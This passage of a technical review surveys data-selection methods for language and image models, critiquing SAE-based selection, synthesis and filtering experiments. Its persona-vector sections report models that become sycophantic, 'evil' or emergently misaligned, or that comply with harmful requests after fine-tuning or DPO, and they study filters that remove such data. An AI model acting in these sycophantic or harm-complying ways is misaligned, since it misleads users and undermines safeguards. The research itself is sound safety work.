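| Longest responses | 19.4 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| #InsTag | 20.7 | 22.4 | – | 25.5 | 30.9 | 32.7 |
| Repr Filter | 21.6 | 23.1 | 27.2 | 25.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| SAE-GreedSelect | 26.8 | 29.8 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 34.8 | 32.0 |
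| SAE-SimScale | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.0 | 25.8 | 29.8 | 33.5 |
| All data | 36.2 | 36.2 | 36.2 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so an accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about two points. With 3,000 Alpaca samples, the model trained on the longest instructions got 164 prompts right, and the SAE-GreedSelect model got 161. The model trained on all of Alpaca got 196. With 3,000 WizardLM samples, the SAE-GreedSelect model scored within a point of the model trained on the full dataset.

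SAE-GreedSelect has two large leads over selecting the longest instructions: 8.5 points on Alpaca with 1,000 samples and 6.5 on WizardLM with 3,000. The other four differences are 1.3 points or less. The 8.5-point lead is doubtful because Yang and colleagues report a score of 24.2 instead of 26.8 for the same setting in another comparison, and using the lower score would reduce the lead to 5.9. They also report both 39.0 and 42.3 on a looser IFEval measure for the model trained on 5,000 Alpaca samples. If these scores come from separate runs, repeating a run can change a score by around three points. Yang and colleagues give no error bars.

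The paper concludes that SAE-SimScale is the better method and reports that it scored 51.0 on the looser measure with 3,000 WizardLM samples. However, the paper's table lists 51.0 for SAE-GreedSelect and 44.2 for SAE-SimScale, which is lower than the scores for both #InsTag and selecting the longest instructions.

The results for different subset sizes are hard to compare because the amount of training also changed. The models trained for 15 epochs on 1,000 or 3,000 samples, 5 epochs on 5,000 and 3 epochs on the full data. The 3,000-sample models processed 45,000 samples in total, while the 5,000-sample models processed 25,000. This may be why several Alpaca scores drop when the subset grows from 3,000 to 5,000 samples. Full-data training on Alpaca processed about 156,000 samples, so some of its advantage could come from longer training.

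The method's most impressive result is on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. With 5,000 WizardLM samples, SAE-GreedSelect had a length-corrected win rate of 22.8%, against 9.6% for Repr Filter, 7.0% for selecting the longest responses and 6.1% for #InsTag. The wide gap is odd, because #InsTag did slightly better than SAE-GreedSelect on strict IFEval accuracy with the same number of samples. Yang and colleagues left the longest-instruction rule out of this comparison, though it was the strongest simple rival on IFEval at that size apart from #InsTag.

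Neither comparison includes a random subset, so the results can show that one selection rule beats another, but not that any of them beats random selection.

### Length as a rival explanation

On Alpaca, the number of active features in a text had a correlation of 0.92 with its length. Yang and colleagues take this to support the earlier idea that long responses make good training data because they contain more to learn. But some of the correlation is automatic, because adding text can never lower the count of distinct features. SAE-GreedSelect does not correct for length, unlike MoNA, which averages features over tokens.

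The IFEval results also fit poorly with the "more to learn" idea. If rich features made good training data, the longest responses should have done well, but they had the lowest score in five of the six columns.

SAE-GreedSelect favors long samples because they have more features and because the algorithm processes them first, when almost any feature is still new. The longest-instruction rule is essentially the same procedure without the feature test, so comparing the two shows what the SAE adds. Yang and colleagues also ran this comparison on Alpaca with Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B, for a total of 12 comparisons. SAE-GreedSelect beat the longest-instruction rule in seven, tied in one and lost in four, with an average lead of 1.6 points. SAE-SimScale beat it in ten, with an average lead of 1.9 points. Two almost identical subsets would be unlikely to differ so consistently, which is another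 reason to think that the code for SAE-SimScale differs from the printed formula.

So the feature test probably helps a little. We don't know how much the length ordering contributes, because nobody ran the algorithm on a shuffled pool. As with MoNA, comparing against a random subset of matching length would also help settle this.

Replacing the SAE made little difference. With SAE-GreedSelect on Alpaca, a public SAE for Google's Gemma model gave 23.7 with 1,000 samples and 31.6 with 3,000, compared with 24.2 and 29.8 for the team's own SAE. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that the method works with any good SAE. We would also expect similar results if the length ordering largely determined which samples were selected, since both runs started from the same sorted list.

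### Writing samples for missing features

No selection rule can cover a feature that is absent from the pool. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, get around this by having a language model write new samples. Their measure, feature activation coverage (FAC), starts from a reference collection of texts that represents the task. Let $F_{\text{ref}}$ be the task-relevant features active in at least one of those texts, and $F_{\text{data}}$ the ones active in the training data. Then

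$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{ref}}|}$$

If the reference texts activate 200 relevant features and the training data activate 150 of them, FAC is 75% and 50 features are missing. The FAC Synthesis method is meant to cover the missing features.

1. GPT-4o-mini reads the ten passages that activate each feature most and judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. Two people checked a sample of the features it had marked as relevant and agreed with 84% to 86% of its choices.
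2. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few texts from a description of the feature. The SAE identifies one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.
3. The model sees this pair as an example of what to do and what to avoid, and writes more texts.
4. The method keeps the new texts that activate the feature most.

One feature responded to questions about whom or what to rob, and the model wrote a query about what to steal from a rich neighbour.

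Li and colleagues compared FAC Synthesis with seven other ways of writing training data, using the same number of new samples for each. The first task was detecting toxic queries, for which they report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), a summary of precision across all levels of recall. About 7% of the test queries were toxic, so a random ranking would score about 7. The second task was predicting which of two answers people prefer. The third was AlpacaEval 2.0, again corrected for answer length.

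| Task | New samples | Baseline | Full human-labelled data | Best rival | FAC Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic queries (AUPRC) | 200 | 39.0 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Preferred answers (accuracy) | 300 | 62.9 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Following instructions (win rate) | 2,000 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 20.3 |

FAC Synthesis came first on all three tasks. Its 3.8-point lead on toxic queries is no larger than either method's standard deviation. Its lead on AlpacaEval is much larger, and the score there varied little between training seeds.

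Some of FAC Synthesis's 23.6-point gain over the baseline on toxic queries may come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts the whole network through small added matrices. FAC Synthesis scored 62.6 with LoRA, but 49.1 when Li and colleagues trained only the final classification layer. The baseline is exactly 38.97 in both sets of results, so they probably measured it only once and reused the score.

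Li and colleagues also ran two controls that Yang and colleagues did not. Writing samples to cover clusters of raw activations scored 45.6, and writing samples for SAE features drawn at random scored 50.6. These controls probably used LoRA too, since other tests in the same appendix scored around 60. In that case, random features achieved half of the gain over the baseline that missing features did. But Li and colleagues state that their tests on this task train only the final layer unless they specify otherwise. If the controls followed that default, they should be compared with the 49.1 for missing features, and random features did slightly better.

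Even then, the random features differ from the chosen ones in two ways, because FAC Synthesis picks features that are both relevant to toxicity and missing from the data, while many random features are neither. For example, one feature that GPT-4o-mini marked as irrelevant responded only to the word "According". The training data held only about 200 toxic samples, so adding more by any method might have helped. Writing samples for relevant features that the data already covered would show whether filling gaps matters.

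Some evidence suggests that covering more of the missing features improves performance. In the tests that trained only the final layer, AUPRC rose from 45.6 to 49.1 as the share of missing features covered rose from 30% to 100%. AUPRC still rose with coverage when the team held the number of samples at 200.

The benefit is much smaller for reasoning. Across three models, FAC Synthesis raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points on school maths and by 0 to 1.5 points on programming problems. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on several layers working together, which an SAE for a single layer would miss.

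### Common and rare features in images

Coverage can also build up over time if the training set changes every epoch. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) apply this to image classifiers in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*. They embed each image with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, convert the embedding into SAE features, and then give the image two scores.

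The representativeness score adds up $1/c_j$ over the common features an image activates, where $c_j$ is the number of classes in which feature $j$ occurs. An image with three common features found in 2, 5 and 10 classes scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. The diversity score adds up $1/n_j$ over all the image's features, where $n_j$ is the number of images that activate feature $j$. A feature found in four images adds 0.25, while one found in 5,000 adds 0.0002, so a single rare feature can account for most of the score.

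After rescaling both scores, the method combines them with a penalty for reuse:

$$H_i(t) = \alpha(t)\,\text{Rep}_i + (1-\alpha(t))\,\text{Div}_i - 0.2\,\log(1+u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the number of epochs that have already used image $i$. The weight $\alpha$ falls during training, so the method starts with typical images and moves on to unusual ones. It takes the same number of images from each class, so a change in the class mix can't explain any gain. In the last 15% of epochs, it uses all the data.

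On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained on a fixed random 30% of the images reached 69.7% accuracy. Drawing a new random 30% every epoch raised this to 75.8%, while the SAE method reached 76.7% and training on all the data reached 78.2%. Changing the subset thus accounts for 6.1 of the SAE method's 7.0-point gain over the fixed subset. The method also trains on all the data in its final epochs, which could explain the other 0.9 points. These epochs raise its computation from 30% to about 40% of that used in full-data training, and Zhou and colleagues don't make clear whether the run with changing random subsets included them. In a separate test with ResNet-50, removing them lowered the method's accuracy by 0.8 points.

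The SAE contributed little in that test. The full method reached 79.1% accuracy, and the reuse penalty alone, without SAE features, reached 78.1%. Adding only the representativeness score to the penalty lowered accuracy to 77.2%.

On ImageNet, the method reached 73.8% with 30% of the images per epoch, compared with 73.1% for ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues ran the method for more epochs so that total computation was the same in both cases.

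The two scores describe what an image looks like and barely detect wrong labels. When the team gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images random labels, accuracy with 30% selection fell from 75.7% to 60.9%. This was still the highest accuracy of the five methods tested, but the drop was also the largest.

### Filtering and ordering problems for reinforcement learning

In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) use SAE features to prepare maths problems for reinforcement learning. In their default training algorithm, GRPO, a model attempts each problem eight times and learns from the attempts that do better than the average for that problem. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the problem in that round.

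SAERL filters the problems with a rule that resembles SAE-GreedSelect but sorts them by the strength of their training signal instead of their text length. A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, attempts every problem, and SAERL computes the gradients for its answers. It projects these gradients onto the directions of the SAE features, averages them over tokens and attempts, and takes absolute values. This gives a vector $g_i$ of 256 numbers that describes how strongly training on problem $i$ would change each feature. SAERL goes through the problems from the largest vector norm to the smallest and keeps a problem only if its vector's cosine similarity to every vector kept so far is below a threshold.

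Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and three problems have the vectors (4, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2). SAERL keeps the first, drops the second because its similarity to the first is 0.95, and keeps the third. Because SAERL takes absolute values, a problem that would strengthen a feature looks the same as one that would weaken it, so SAERL could discard one of them as a duplicate.

Finally, it adds back the problems that the small model failed in all eight attempts, since a better model should eventually learn to solve them. The final set contains 44,510 of the 103,022 problems in the DeepMath collection.

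SAERL also orders the training problems. It divides them into ten groups by their SAE activations and estimates each problem's difficulty from those activations and simple statistics such as length. Training moves from easy to hard within each group. Each batch of 128 problems comes mostly from one group, with eight swapped in from another.

The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, after the same number of training steps.

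| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All problems, ordinary GRPO | 49.5 |
| IRDS, another selector based on SAE coverage | 50.1 |
| Filtering with raw gradients | 50.8 |
| Filtering with SAE gradients | 52.4 |
| Ordering with raw activations | 50.3 |
| Ordering with SAE activations | 52.5 |
| SAERL (filtering and ordering) | 52.6 |

SAERL gained 3.1 points over ordinary GRPO on this model. It gained 1.9 points (60.0 to 61.9) on a seven-billion-parameter model, using the problems it had selected with the smaller one. One of the six benchmarks, AIME, has only 30 problems, and Jing and colleagues counted an AIME problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. When they averaged over the attempts instead, as they did for the other benchmarks, the gain on the smaller model was 2.2 points.

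Filtering or ordering alone gave nearly all the accuracy gain of using both. Using both did speed up learning, with a set of target scores reached in 333 steps on average, compared with 427 for filtering alone and 437 for ordering alone.

Unlike most studies of SAE-based selection, this one compares SAE features with the raw signals they come from. The SAE versions did better by 1.6 and 2.2 points. The choice of SAE also mattered. Ordering the problems with an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B instead of one for Qwen3-1.7B reduced the average from 52.5 to 50.4, which is less than a point above ordinary GRPO.

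Jing and colleagues did not train a model on a random set of 44,510 problems for comparison. In 900 steps, a model goes through the full collection about 1.1 times but the smaller set about 2.6 times, so repetition could account for some of the gain. The filter also removes all the problems that the small model solves every time, because they have no gradient. A rule that dropped only those problems would need no SAE, and so would avoid the 468 GPU hours that it took to train the team's two SAEs. The filtering itself took another 33 GPU hours.

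## Removing samples that would teach an unwanted trait (persona vectors, 2025)

Selection can also be used to change a model's behavior rather than raise its accuracy. Fine-tuning sometimes gives a language model an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed finding the samples that would teach such a trait before training. Their method looks for a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait and measures how far each sample's activations lie along it.

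Reading training data does not always reveal that it will teach a model an unwanted trait. As *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on maths problems with invalid solutions made models more "evil", meaning more inclined to harm or manipulate people. This is a case of emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples causes bad behaviour on unrelated subjects.

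### Extracting the direction

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and adapts it for models that cannot yet follow instructions.

1. Write two opposing instructions, one that asks for the trait and one that asks for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under each instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction, which gave 100 answers per persona.
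3. Have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended behaviour and for coherence, and discard the answers that fall short on either.
4. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers. This gives a mean $\bar{h}^+$ for answers with the trait and $\bar{h}^-$ for answers without it.
5. Subtract to get the persona vector, $v = \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-$.

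One can test whether $v$ has a causal effect on the trait by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes, which should strengthen the trait. The direction seems to persist as a model trains. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from OLMo-3-7B after as little as 0.22% of its pretraining, and these vectors could still steer the finished model.

### Scoring a sample

A training sample consists of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The model also writes its own response $y'$ to the same prompt. With $a$ for the average activation over a response, the score is the projection difference, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write as

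$$s(x, y) = v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. They average (4, 5) for sycophantic answers and (1, 1) for candid ones, so the difference is (3, 4). Scaling this to length 1 gives the sycophancy vector, (0.6, 0.8). In the first invented sample below, a user gets a date wrong and the training response agrees, though the model would have corrected it. In the second, a user asks for praise for a poem, and both the training response and the model's own response give it.

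| Sample | Training response | Its projection | Model's own response | Its projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | (3, 4) | 5.0 | (3, −1) | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Praise for a poem | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 0.6 |

The poem response is more sycophantic than the wrong-date response, but training on it would change the model little because the model already answers that way. The projection difference therefore ranks the wrong-date response first.

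Writing a response to every prompt takes time, so Kowal and colleagues also tested a shortcut called the vector filter, which uses only the training response and would rank the poem first. On 1,000 samples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference and 1,161 seconds for an influence estimate.

They derive the projection difference from an influence estimate, but only by ignoring how a weight change made for one text affects the activations for another, which is a large simplification. In their tests, vector-based scores generally agreed more closely with each other than with ordinary influence estimates.

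### Removing samples and retraining

*Knowingly Wrong* reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. Because that result describes models after training, testing the score as a filter requires removing samples and training again.

Kowal and colleagues did this with four datasets. Half of each was ordinary, and the other half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong maths solutions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and had a judge model rate the answers for evil and sycophancy. Removing the highest-scoring samples lowered the trait substantially in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% often produced a worse model than training on the whole mixture, so a small share of the samples causes much of the harm.

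The scores worked best when the training data resembled the unwanted behaviour, as with bad medical advice and evil. They worked worst on the maths data, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely and the projection difference was less reliable than influence estimates. A filter is most needed for samples like wrong maths answers, which do not resemble evil.

For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, the projection difference was the best method on the opinion and medical data. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own response helped because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, as in the poem example.

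### Ordinary chat data

The same team also filtered OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which is toxic. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2-7B on the dataset raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and raised its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of samples that the vector filter rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same MTBench score.

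The model therefore lost no measured ability, but its evil score fell by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The score also rose with the amount of training data, so removing a random 5% of the samples might have achieved part of the reduction. Kowal and colleagues don't report a score for random removal.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar score with a safety classifier that reads the text. It addresses the known problem that harmless instruction data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Its direction runs from refusing such requests to complying with them. To save time, it uses the model's activation at the last token of the prompt in place of the model's own response.

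They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 samples each method ranked most or least risky. The table shows the share of harmful requests in one benchmark, DirectHarm4, that the model answered after fine-tuning. It answered 11% before fine-tuning. Dolly, like Alpaca, is a public instruction dataset.

| Ranking method | Alpaca, most risky | Alpaca, least risky | Dolly, most risky | Dolly, least risky |
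|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (reads the text) | 40.3% | 18.8% | 40.8% | 55.3% |
| Compliance direction | 47.0% | 0.8% | 84.8% | 3.3% |
| Random 1,000 | 26.3% | 26.3% | 21.5% | 21.5% |

Training on the Dolly samples that Llama Guard rated safest did more damage than training on a random set or on the samples it rated riskiest. Llama Guard detects harmful content, which almost none of these samples contain. The compliance direction was far better at separating the more damaging samples from the less damaging ones.

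Errors in the paper's reported results make its comparison with rival methods less trustworthy, though they do not affect the rows above. For one rival, 16 of 18 results are identical for the riskiest and least risky samples, although the two sets should have produced very different models. For another, three results on Llama-3-8B exactly match the unfiltered results for Qwen2.5-7B.

In a more practical test, Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest fifth of 10,000 samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 62% to 33% with Alpaca and from 81% to 47% with Dolly. They did not remove a random fifth for comparison. Training on fewer samples also lowers the rate (1,000 random Alpaca samples gave 26%), but going from 10,000 samples to 8,000 is unlikely to halve it. The filtered models still answered harmful requests three to four times as often as the original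 model.

### Activations against a judge that reads every sample

Llama Guard is a weak baseline because it was trained for content safety, and nearly all of these samples are harmless to read. A general language model can look for any behaviour described to it. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee) compares a language model given such a description with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. The probe learns from invented answers that show a behaviour strongly or show its opposite, so it is close to a persona vector. Like the vector filter, it does not take the model's own response into account.

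To test the methods, the team mixed 6,000 samples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. After each method removed 6,000 samples, the team retrained the model and counted its misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions.

| Removal method | Misaligned answers | Harmful samples removed | Ordinary samples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 13.9% | 3,019 | 2,981 |
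| Influence estimate | 12.2% | 4,249 | 1,751 |
| Activation shift during fine-tuning | 6.1% | 4,058 | 1,942 |
| Probe | 2.7% | 4,583 | 1,417 |
| Language-model judge | 0.0% | 5,837 | 163 |

The probe did much better than random removal, and the judge did better still while removing far fewer ordinary samples. Bad financial advice is easy to recognise by reading it, so this test favours a judge. It also favours accurate methods in general, because the number of samples removed matched the number of harmful samples, which nobody would know in practice.

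The influence estimate removed more harmful samples than the activation-shift method, but the model trained on the remaining data gave twice as many misaligned answers. Some harmful samples probably do more harm than others, as Kowal and colleagues also observed, so counting the harmful samples a filter removes is a poor substitute for retraining the model and testing it.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by Xiao and Aranguri at the interpretability company Goodfire, found that a probe outperformed a judge. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. After DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B answered harmful requests that it had previously refused if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

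An extension of persona vectors scores training pairs, each made up of a preferred and a rejected response. The probe is the model's average activation on its new, harmful answers minus its average activation on its old refusals, over 150 prompts. Each pair's vector is the activation on the preferred response minus that on the rejected one, and the pair's score is the cosine similarity between this vector and the probe. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response answered a crude or explicit request and the rejected response refused it.

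Removing the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, and repeating DPO cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by a judge rating toxicity or by an influence method cut it by less, though both did better than the probe at the smallest number of removals tested. The experiment also tested removing pairs at random. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the top-ranked pairs, instead of removing them, cut the behaviour by 78%.

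The judge's task was harder here than in Rosser and Lee's test because it rated how toxic each response was, while the problem was a specific habit of complying when a request included a formatting instruction. Asking it to consider instruction-following as well did not help. The probe came directly from examples of the habit, so building it requires a model that has already learned the habit. This probe can therefore diagnose the problem after training, whereas the projection difference can screen data beforehand.

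Goodfire estimates that running the probe costs about $30, compared with $500 for the judge, but this excludes the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the team had two versions of the model answer each of 8,000 requests 100 times with formatting instructions and 100 times without. A judge scored all 3.2 million answers, compared with about 756,000 responses in the training data. At the same price per answer, building the probe would cost over $2,000.

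### Traits that removal does not remove

In all the successes above, some of the samples visibly display the trait. Rosser and Lee also tested filtering on seven broader habits that OLMo 3 picks up in instruction tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 samples by several methods, including the probe and the judge, and removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, this generally worked no better than removing samples at random.

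Only about 0.2% of the samples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% of samples most associated with it did not make the trained model use it less. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had already learned the character of a typical assistant earlier in training, and that almost any instruction data brings it out. They trained on only 1% of the full dataset, using a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, so the result may not hold at full scale.

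Sycophancy can be equally hard to filter. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Only 11 of some 260,000 training pairs contained a factual correction by the user, and none of those showed sycophancy. Removing up to 60,000 pairs with Goodfire's method had little effect.

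The cause was which models had written the responses. In about half the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred response and a small one wrote the rejected response, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. DPO moves the trained model toward the large model and away from the small one in every respect, including ones that no single pair reveals. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the sycophancy rate was 35%, and with the labels reversed it was 0.6%. A signal this weak in each sample is hard to detect with any score computed one sample at a time.

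Replacing responses can remove a trait that persists when samples are dropped. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a Gemini model fine-tuned on another Gemini model's responses learned to doubt that the year was 2026. A judge found 734 of 10,000 prompts where a response mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect, but keeping them and replacing their responses with ones from a different model family removed the trait. Without those prompts, nothing in the data taught the model how to treat dates, and its behaviour on dates followed from the remaining Gemini responses.

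Another option is to keep all the data and use the trait's direction during training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that penalising the model for relying on the sycophancy direction stopped sycophancy from rising under DPO and preserved the other gains from the same data, while filtering did not stop the rise.

### What the direction captures

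Persona vectors can only detect traits that someone has thought to look for. Even then, the standard procedure fails for some traits because the model does not display them on request, though *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recovered directions for such traits from related fine-tuned models. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be used without naming a trait in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) test which SAE features differ significantly between preferred and rejected responses, then show the concepts to a person, who decides which ones the model should not learn. They found in this way that a common preference dataset weakened a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards). But for broad traits, removing the tokens that expressed the concept was less reliable than steering the model or changing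 its reward during training.

The vector may also capture more than the trait. Answers written under opposing instructions can differ in length, tone and vocabulary, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of eliciting a persona gave vectors that captured different aspects of it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their riskiest samples tended to be open-ended questions with long responses. Selection can also favour short samples, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) avoids cosine similarity on the grounds that it would do so whatever the samples contained. As with MoNA, the random baseline should match the chosen samples in length.

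A sample's form matters as well as its content. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on certain human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses made from the same content did. A score that responds mainly to content would discard both, including the documents that did not reliably cause misalignment.

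Removing samples unnecessarily has drawbacks. In Rosser and Lee's test, the probe discarded almost a quarter of the ordinary conversations. Goodfire's filter left maths and instruction-following scores roughly unchanged but made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. In one of the pairs it ranked highest, the preferred response was a poem mocking a public figure. In one of those it ranked lowest, the preferred response was a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's programme. Removing pairs like the first and keeping pairs like the second would probably make a model more cautious in general.

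## Whether selected subsets beat random ones

Most of the gains from explanation scores are a few points or less, and several of the experiments did not include a randomly selected subset for comparison. Larger studies of other selection methods have made this comparison more carefully, and many of those methods did not beat random selection.

### What a fair comparison needs

The selected and random subsets should be the same size, and the models should take the same number of training steps. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) keeps the number of steps equal by training on $n$ samples for $16{,}384/n$ epochs, so 1,024 samples get 16 epochs and 8,192 get two. With batches of 16, every model takes 1,024 steps. The paper also tunes the learning rate on random subsets, which puts its own method at a slight disadvantage.

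A comparison of selected and random subsets needs several runs of each. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, trained Llama-3-8B on five random subsets from the same pool, and the average scores ranged from 51.6 to 54.0. A method tested against only one of those subsets could seem to gain or lose two points by luck.

Comparison with a random subset shows whether a method does more than reduce the amount of data. Other comparisons test more specific explanations. *OnceSelect* (2026), which selects training data for models that process both images and text, includes a comparison with the longest samples to test whether a gain comes only from having more tokens. A full set of comparisons for an explanation score would look like this.

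| Comparison arm | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random subset of the same size | Training on less data is enough |
| Random subset with matching lengths | The selected samples are just longer or shorter |
| Random subset with a matching class mix | The rule only changed how common each class is |
| Same selection rule on ordinary embeddings | Any good description of the samples would do |

The last arm isolates what the explanation adds. Nayak and colleagues split every targeted selection method into a representation, which turns each sample into a vector, and an algorithm, which picks samples using the distances between vectors. If a new method changes both and performs better, either change could be responsible for the gain.

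Ma and colleagues come close to this control with a baseline that matches samples to the task using BGE, an ordinary text-embedding model. On OpenHermes, the larger pool, BGE achieved 64% of MoNA's gain over random selection for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 82% for LLaMA-2-13B and 90% for OLMo-7B. On the smaller pool, it achieved only 22% of the gain for OLMo-7B and scored below random selection for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The SAE features may therefore add something, but on OpenHermes most of the benefit came simply from matching samples to the task. MoNA's features also come from a different model than BGE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of representation.

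### How small a gain a test can detect

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that it could have contained. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 35% accuracy on 500 questions is $\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65/500} = 0.021$, or 2.1 points. For the difference between two such models tested on separate sets of questions, it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 3.0 points. By the usual standard, a difference should be about twice its standard error, here six points, before we rule out chance.

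The error is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Only the questions on which they disagree then affect the comparison. If the first model alone is right on $b$ questions and the second alone is right on $c$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In its headline result, IGDS scored 37.8% on 500 maths problems, against 32.2% for full-data training. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error is 3.0 points and the 5.6-point gain is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A paired comparison would depend on how many problems the models disagreed on. If they disagreed on 100, split 64 to 36 in favour of IGDS, the standard error would be 2.0 points and the gain would be 2.8 standard errors. With 200 disagreements,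 split 114 to 86, the gain would again be borderline.

This gain was also the largest of the nine that Shi and colleagues report over full-data training, which makes it more likely to be partly due to luck. The 8.6-point gain over a random half is more convincing, at 2.9 standard errors even if we treat the scores as independent. None of these calculations include the variation between training runs, which only repeated runs can measure.

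Detecting smaller gains requires far larger tests. At 35% accuracy, a one-point difference between two models reaches two standard errors only with about 18,000 questions per model if each answers an independent sample of questions. If both answer the same questions and disagree on a fifth of them, about 8,000 questions are enough.

### Selection for language models

Xia and colleagues tested selection methods on much larger pools than most earlier work had used. One was OpenHermes-2.5, with a million samples, and the other was 440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT from the WildChat collection. They chose 10,000 samples with each of six methods and fine-tuned two models. Four methods score samples individually: LESS, IFD, cross-entropy (which takes the highest losses) and SelectIT (which uses the model's own quality ratings). The other two, DiverseEvol and ZIP, are designed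 to select a varied set. The table gives averages over six scores on five benchmarks.

| Pool and model | Five random subsets | Best method | Worst method | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | 51.6 to 54.0 | 53.5 (DiverseEvol) | 47.6 (cross-entropy) | 57.2 |
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 57.0 to 59.3 | 59.6 (DiverseEvol) | 54.0 (cross-entropy) | 59.7 |
| WildChat, Llama-3-8B | 52.8 to 54.4 | 54.6 (ZIP) | 51.2 (SelectIT) | 54.6 |
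| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 58.5 to 59.6 | 60.5 (ZIP) | 53.8 (LESS) | 61.7 |

Six methods in four settings give 24 results, each compared with five random subsets. Five results were better than all five random subsets, and ten were worse than all five. A sixth random subset would beat the other five one time in six, so we would expect about four such wins in 24 by chance.

Xia and colleagues also ran significance tests and found no method significantly better than random selection. These tests are weak evidence because they pool scores from different benchmarks, which range from about 35% to over 80% in a single run. That spread hides a difference of one or two points between methods. The comparison with LESS is also unfair, because LESS needs examples of a target task and the team instead gave it 1,000 random samples from each pool.

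In another experiment, they grouped similar samples into clusters and favoured long samples within each cluster. Llama-3-8B scored 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, higher than with any of the six methods or any random subset, but Qwen2-7B did no better than with random selection.

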